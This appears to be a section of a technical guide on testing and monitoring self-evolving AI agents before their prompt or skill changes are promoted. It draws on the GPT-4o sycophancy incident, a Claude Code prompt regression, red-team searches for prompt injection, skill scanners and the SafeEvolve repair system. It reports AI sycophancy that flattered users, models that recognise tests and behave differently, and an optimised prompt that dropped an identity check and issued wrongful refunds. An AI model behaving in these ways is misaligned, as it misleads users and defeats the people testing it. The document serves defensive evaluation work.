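Testers need a list of forbidden outcomes before they can search for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

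OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

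An adversarial gate might well have passed the sycophantic release too. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but here the users were ordinary people and the harmful behaviour looked like friendliness. Flattery was not on the list of harms, so an adversarial search based on that list would not have counted it as a failure. Once sycophancy was on the list, a fixed set of everyday conversations could have measured it without any attacker.

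OpenAI's update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update changed the model's weights, not a prompt or a skill, so it doesn't show how often an optimiser would cause such a fault. But a prompt optimiser that scores replies by user ratings would also reward replies that please users.

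The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

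In a more recent case, a change to prompt text harmed the quality of an agent's work rather than its safety. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to the coding agent's system prompt to shorten its replies. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic released the change on 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. Combined with other prompt changes, the line made the agent worse at coding. Engineers then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop with both models they examined, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

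Both companies had tested their changes, and both later found the fault by measuring something their tests had left out. Adding more tests may still not be enough. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in deployment.

### Testing and monitoring after promotion

The gate therefore needs to be part of a longer process, which should start with a test of the whole library. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) provides a procedure that developers could adopt. Its researchers saved a copy of the agent's stored skills or memories before learning and after each of five updates, then tested every copy on held-out tasks. A developer could run the adversarial search on the same copies and keep each as a snapshot. Chen and colleagues also describe ChainGuard, which checks how a new skill could combine with those already installed and blocks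 any harmful chain it detects.

Pruning the skill library makes it easier to test skills together, because a smaller library has fewer combinations that could go wrong. Maintaining the library can also make a system more useful. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports on a system that scored 35.6% on travel-planning tasks with regular pruning and merging, and 31.1% without. In another system, maintenance raised success on simulated household tasks from 71.9% to 79.5%.

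Developers can look for unlisted harms by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They took each conversation up to a user's message, let the new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For those involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from a set of difficult prompts.

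Those difficult prompts were real ones that had caused trouble before, so the result is evidence against relying on old failures and not against adaptive search. Replay also has clear limits:

- It was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model.
- One behaviour turned out to be 21 times more common than predicted.
- A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million.

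Replaying last month's conversations would be a good way to check how the shop's assistant treats honest customers, but those conversations would include few skilled impostors. The method also predicts only one reply at a time, and an agent needs simulated tools so that the replay doesn't issue real refunds. Williams and colleagues tested the method only on models, so its value for evolved skills is unproven.

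Gradual rollout limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and a new skill causes a wrongful refund in 0.1% of them. Over ten days, a full release would cause about 100 wrongful refunds. A release to 1% of requests would cause about one, with a 63% chance of at least one that the shop could notice. But the smaller release reveals the fault only if somebody recognises the failure. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o, for example, reached real users but measured whether they liked the model. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for prompt changes that could reduce quality, but it hasn't yet published results from them.

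The evidence for monitoring is stronger, because monitoring led both companies to problems their tests had missed, but it can be slow. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but three separate faults affected different users at different times, and at first the company couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

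User feedback is also a poor way to detect fraud, since an impostor who gets a refund won't complain. The shop should instead look for payments to unfamiliar accounts and repeated failed attempts, and set a payment limit in code to cap the loss in the meantime.

Lineage records should show which conversation produced each skill and which other skills the agent could see when writing it, so that developers can find the descendants of a faulty skill. There is little direct evidence for this. The main result comes from the Tencent team, which recovered 6.7 points by removing whole lineages but only 1.7 by removing the source skills alone.

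Snapshots are easier to justify because nobody has to judge which skills are related. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes Memento-Skills, a system that tests each revised skill and can return to the earlier version. A useful snapshot should include the prompt, the whole skill library, the agent's memory and the versions of its model and tools. After restoring one, the shop should rerun the attack that exposed the fault, remove the conversations from which the agent learned it, and test again once the agent has resumed learning.

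## What the gate costs in money, time and usefulness

Snapshots and monitoring can run in the background, but an adversarial search costs money and delays every promotion until it finishes. The gate will also block some good candidates, so a strict gate can leave the agent less useful than it could have been.

### The price of one search

The refund test ran two versions of the prompt on 200 scenarios, with up to 20 attempts per scenario for each version, or at most 8,000 conversations. If each conversation lasts five turns, with one call to the attacker model and one to the agent's model per turn, and one call to the judge at the end, it takes 11 calls. The maximum is then 88,000 calls, which would cost $176 at an assumed $0.002 per call.

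Security Boulevard's *8 Self-Evolving Skills Hermes Agent Writes on Its Own* (2026) puts the cost of an optimisation run in Nous Research's self-evolution project at roughly $2 to $10. Testing the winning candidate would therefore cost 18 to 88 times as much as producing it. Testing one prompt a week for promotion would cost about $9,200 a year, and testing one a day would cost about $64,000.

Those totals depend heavily on the assumptions about calls and prices:

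| Change to the assumptions | Cost of the test |
|---|---|
| None | $176 |
| The agent's side of each conversation costs $0.025 | $296 |
| The agent makes three model calls per turn, to use its tools | $336 |
| The agent's model costs ten times as much per call | $896 |
| All three models cost ten times as much per call | $1,760 |

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) priced nine ordinary agent sessions, the most expensive of which cost $0.025. The study also tested attacks designed to run up the victim's bill. The worst cost $3.40 in a single session, as much as 155 conversations in the basic budget. A gate therefore needs a hard spending cap on each conversation.

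CodeSOTA's cost comparison *Hermes Agent* estimates that moving an agent's tool-use steps from Claude Opus 4.6 to the cheapest paid models would cut its spending per token by about 90%, so a tenfold range in prices is realistic. The developer can use cheap models for the attacker and the judge, though a weaker attacker will find fewer problems. The agent itself has to run on its production model.

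A flat price per call also underestimates the cost of judging, because the judge reads the whole conversation. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a red-teaming system in which three models judge every attempt, judging took 54% to 72% of the money spent. If judging took 60% here, the total would rise from $176 to $400.

Staff time may cost more than the models. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe conversations would produce about 160 false alarms in this test. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 13 hours and cost about $670 at $50 an hour. A program that reads the payment ledger and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about eight, which would take 40 minutes to check. Writing that program would probably save the shop more than switching to cheaper models.

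The waiting time depends on the search method. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that, with two graphics processors and Claude Haiku 5.5 as the target, its own method makes about 100 attempts per minute and PIMiner, an earlier method, makes about two. At those speeds, 8,000 attempts would take 80 minutes with AutoPI and about 67 hours with PIMiner. The faster test could run overnight, before a new prompt or skill goes into production in the morning. Either test would delay new skills in Hermes, which by default puts them into use immediately.

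### Cheaper searches

Stopping attacks on a scenario after the first confirmed success would save little in the refund test. Only 18 of the 400 searches succeeded, so early stopping would avoid at most 342 of the 8,000 conversations, or about 4%.

Stopping the whole test once the verdict is certain saves much more. With 200 scenarios and a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points, a single new failure blocks a candidate because it raises the upper bound on the rate of new failures to about 2.4%. The refund candidate had 11 new failures, so if the scenarios ran in random order, the first would appear after about 17 scenarios. With the incumbent's results already on file, the gate could reject the candidate for about $7.50 instead of the $88 that a full search of one version costs. But the developers would see one failing conversation instead of 11, and might fix only that failure. Testing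 a candidate that passes would still cost the full $88.

Cutting the attempts from 20 to 10 halves the bill. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which introduced PIMiner, uses a limit of 10. However, in tests reported in *AutoPI*, PIMiner's success rate kept rising until attempt 44, so a limit of 10 would miss some faults that a patient attacker could find.

Reusing the incumbent's old results also halves the cost. Those results go out of date when the shop changes the model, the tools, the attacker or the judge. They may also overstate the incumbent's performance, because it was promoted for doing well on that same test. It would probably fail a few more scenarios on a fresh run, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the candidate.

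Reusing attacks is cheaper still. The two runs that developed attack strategies for *AutoRISE* cost $115.85 and took about 15 hours. Testing each additional model then cost $1 to $3. PIMiner's preparation cost about $20, not counting the Claude Code subscription used for much of the work. Some systems cost far more to develop. One run of *AgenticRed* (2026), which searches for better attack systems, took five days and cost $500 to $1,000. A team could pay this once and replay the resulting attacks on every edit. But if the replay can't adapt to the new prompt, it has the same weakness as any other regression suite.

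The shop could also test several edits together. Suppose 5% of edits are unsafe and the search always catches them. A bundle of five passes 77% of the time, and when it fails, the developers test each edit separately. They run an average of 2.1 searches per bundle instead of five. If 20% of edits are unsafe, the average rises to 4.4 and most of the saving disappears. A joint test can reveal conflicts between edits but also hide faults. For example, an edit that makes the assistant refuse more often might mask another that weakens the identity check. Safe edits also have to wait until the bundle is full.

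### Good candidates that the gate blocks

A strict test can reject a candidate that is as safe as the incumbent. Suppose such a candidate has a 0.5% chance of a new failure in each scenario because of random variation, and fixes about as many failures as it adds. If one new failure in 200 scenarios blocks it, regardless of the fixes, the gate will reject it 63% of the time. With 600 scenarios and the same 2-point margin, the gate can allow six new failures and the rejection rate falls to about 3%, but comparing two versions then costs $528 instead of $176.

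Text scanners take much less computing, but they can also block good skills. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on his small firm's 53 skills. By his count it flagged 39 and advised against installing 15, although his breakdown of 23 cautions and 15 rejections adds up to 38. Almost all of the 15 were official plugins. The scanner flagged one skill for prompt injection because it quoted an attack phrase while warning the agent to ignore such phrases. It gave another a warning because the skill's evaluation scripts read settings and started programs, as such scripts normally do.

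This anecdote covers one firm and one scanner, run without its language-model checks. Churchill explains only two of the false alarms, and an official plugin isn't necessarily safe. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study with several NVIDIA researchers, also describes SkillSpector's findings as advisory and not enough on their own to block a skill.

Controlled tests give very different rates. These come from *The Devil Wears Markdown* and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026):

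| Source | Detector | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious skills caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco's scanner, default settings | 55% (33 of 60) | 91% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco's scanner with a language model | 67% (40 of 60) | 85% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Text scan, sandbox run and language model | 8% (5 of 60) | 85% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco's scanner, local settings | 1.1% | 2.5% |
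| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector, text patterns only | 0.55% | 0% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 49.9% | 25.3% |

Cisco's scanner flagged over half the harmless skills in one study and about one in 90 in the other, but the studies used different settings and skills. SkillFortify's developers recorded no false alarms on 270 harmless skills in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), but they generated those skills themselves and warned that real ones would be a harder test. A published false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how a scanner will perform on someone else's library.

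Scanners also give conflicting results. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners conflicted on 38% of the skills they all covered, and between a quarter and half of each scanner's flags were wrong by the researchers' reference standard. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills, and only 33 were flagged by all five. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would therefore reject many good skills, while blocking only those that all scanners flag would stop almost nothing.

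The third row of the table is more encouraging, because evidence from running the skills helped bring false alarms down to 8%. All these tests used third-party skills, some of them malicious. None measured how often an adversarial search blocks a good skill that an agent wrote for itself.

### Repairing skills with SafeEvolve

Instead of rejecting a skill, a developer can try to remove only the unsafe part. SafeEvolve, the remedy proposed in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, works as follows:

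1. A critic, which is a language model, reads the new skill and its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks any unsafe passages.
2. A deleter, also a language model, removes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything, even a safeguard.
3. The critic reads the result. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. The deleter gets at most two tries.
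4. When the agent needs a skill, the software favours those with high usefulness and low risk.
5. The software retires a skill after two harmful tasks in which the agent had retrieved it, or once its risk reaches 0.6. It also retires skills that prove useless.

SafeEvolve's critic only reads skills and never attacks the agent. SafeEvolve also isn't strictly a gate, because a skill that the deleter can't repair still enters the library, with the critic's findings attached.

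The researchers tested it on OpenClaw with two evolution methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. Each method had 75 harmless tasks in new sessions, so the percentages convert to these counts out of 150:

| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 (21.3%) | 80 (53.3%) |
| Usefulness signals only | 12 (8.0%) | 108 (72.0%) |
| ClawKeeper | 11 (7.3%) | 89 (59.3%) |
| SecureClaw | 7 (4.7%) | 90 (60.0%) |
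| SafeEvolve | 6 (4.0%) | 61 (40.7%) |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 8 (5.3%) | 78 (52.0%) |

SafeEvolve prevented most of the harm, but the agent completed 19 fewer tasks than with no protection. The second version, SafeEvolve-UP, tests each repaired skill by replaying it on a few harmless tasks before accepting it, and puts doubtful skills in a reversible quarantine before retiring them. It recovered most of the lost usefulness but had two more harmful cases.

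The version with only usefulness signals is a control that managed the library at the same points and with the same size limit. Its only signal was whether the agent completed harmless tasks, and it didn't repair skills, but it still cut harm from 32 cases to 12. The difference between its 12 cases and SafeEvolve's 6 has a p-value of about 0.2, even counting all tasks as independent, so the experiment doesn't establish what the safety signal adds. The difference in completed tasks, 108 against 61, is far too large to be due to chance.

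The results also differed between the two evolution methods. With EvoSkill, the control eliminated all 21 harmful cases, while SafeEvolve left one. With AutoSkill, the control had 12 harmful cases, one more than with no protection, while SafeEvolve had 5. A safety signal may therefore matter more for AutoSkill, though 5 harmful cases versus 12 in 75 tasks is weak evidence.

Retirement seems to cause much of SafeEvolve's loss of usefulness. When the researchers switched off safety-based retirement, the agent completed 91 tasks instead of 61, and harmful cases rose from 6 to 8. This version was as safe as SafeEvolve-UP and more useful, although it retrieved unsafe skills twice as often as the full system. SecureClaw, which applies fixed security rules to OpenClaw, had one more harmful case than SafeEvolve but completed 29 more tasks.

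Judge errors make such small differences even less certain. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge wrongly flagged 12 of about 270 harmless runs, or 4.4%, which is higher than the harm rate measured for SafeEvolve. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower.

None of these protections did much to stop the agent from carrying out openly malicious requests. It carried out 70.4% of them with no protection and 66.0% with SafeEvolve, so the shop would still need to test its assistant against impostors.

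### Rejecting, repairing or asking a person

SafeEvolve couldn't repair a skill that, like the refund prompt, had lost its identity check. Its critic compares each revision with earlier versions to find lost checks, so it might detect the problem. But its deleter can only remove or narrow text, so it couldn't restore the missing line, and the skill would enter the library with a warning.

Rejecting the candidate is simple and often inexpensive. The shop keeps the incumbent and forgoes the three extra conversations out of 50 that the candidate would have completed, until the optimiser finds something better, perhaps for another $2 to $10. Rejection is a worse choice when the candidate also fixes a known fault in the incumbent, because that fault then stays in production.

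A repair that can add text could restore the identity check and might keep part of the gain. But the repaired version is a new candidate, so it needs another search, at $88 or more, and uses another share of the error budget. Developers should also repeat the usefulness test, since the restored line may bring back the failures that led the optimiser to remove it.

A person can do both jobs and can recognise when the judge was wrong. *The Devil Wears Markdown* keeps the workload down by reserving human review for cases that its software can't settle after three rounds of reasoning. People make mistakes too. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, pairs of annotators disagreed on about 6% of the labels. Churchill also warns that teams stop reading a tool's findings once they learn that most are false, so a team that wants careful reviews has to reduce false alarms first.

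### Choosing which changes get the full search

Let p be the chance that a candidate is unsafe, s the chance that the search catches an unsafe one, and L the loss that catching it prevents. Let C be the cost of the search, b the chance that it blocks a safe candidate, and V the value of that candidate. The search is worth its cost if

p × s × L > C + (1 − p) × b × V

Suppose each test catches 80% of unsafe candidates, releasing an unsafe candidate costs $5,000, and a safe candidate is worth $1,000. The strict 200-scenario test costs $176 and blocks 63% of safe candidates, so it pays for itself only if more than 17% of candidates are unsafe. The 600-scenario test costs $528 but blocks only 3% of safe candidates, which lowers that threshold to 14%. The larger test is the better buy because blocking safe candidates costs more than the extra model calls.

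The potential loss, L, matters even more. If L is $100,000, the larger test pays for itself when only 0.7% of candidates are unsafe, but if L is $500, it never does. L depends mostly on what the agent can do, so an edit that would hardly matter in an assistant that suggests recipes may need the full search in one that pays out money.

Rules based on the edit itself are less reliable. A harmful edit can be one short line that doesn't change the agent's tools or permissions, as in the refund candidate. Running the full search whenever a protected line changes would catch the deleted identity check, but not the later rule against asking for the same information twice.

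A scanner could select which edits go through the full search, but the savings would depend on its error rates. If 5% of edits were unsafe, a scanner with the 55% false-alarm rate in the table would send more than half of all edits to the full search. A scanner that performed like Cisco's in *MaliciousSkillBench* would send about 1%, but it would miss almost all the unsafe edits.

A short search on every edit looks better. Making five attempts in each of 50 of the 200 scenarios, on the candidate alone, would cost $5.50, about as much as an optimisation run. Fifty scenarios chosen at random have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 11 in which the refund candidate newly fails. If five attempts reveal each fault only half the time, the chance of catching the candidate is still a little under 80%. Suspicious candidates could then go to the full search. The short search would usually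 miss a subtler fault that shows up in two of the 200 scenarios.

The shop can measure what its rule misses by running the full search on a random tenth of the edits that the rule would exempt. At $176 per search, this adds an average of about $18 per exempt edit. With one exempt edit a day, running 30 of these searches takes about ten months. Even if they find nothing, up to 10% of exempt edits could still contain faults that the full search would catch.
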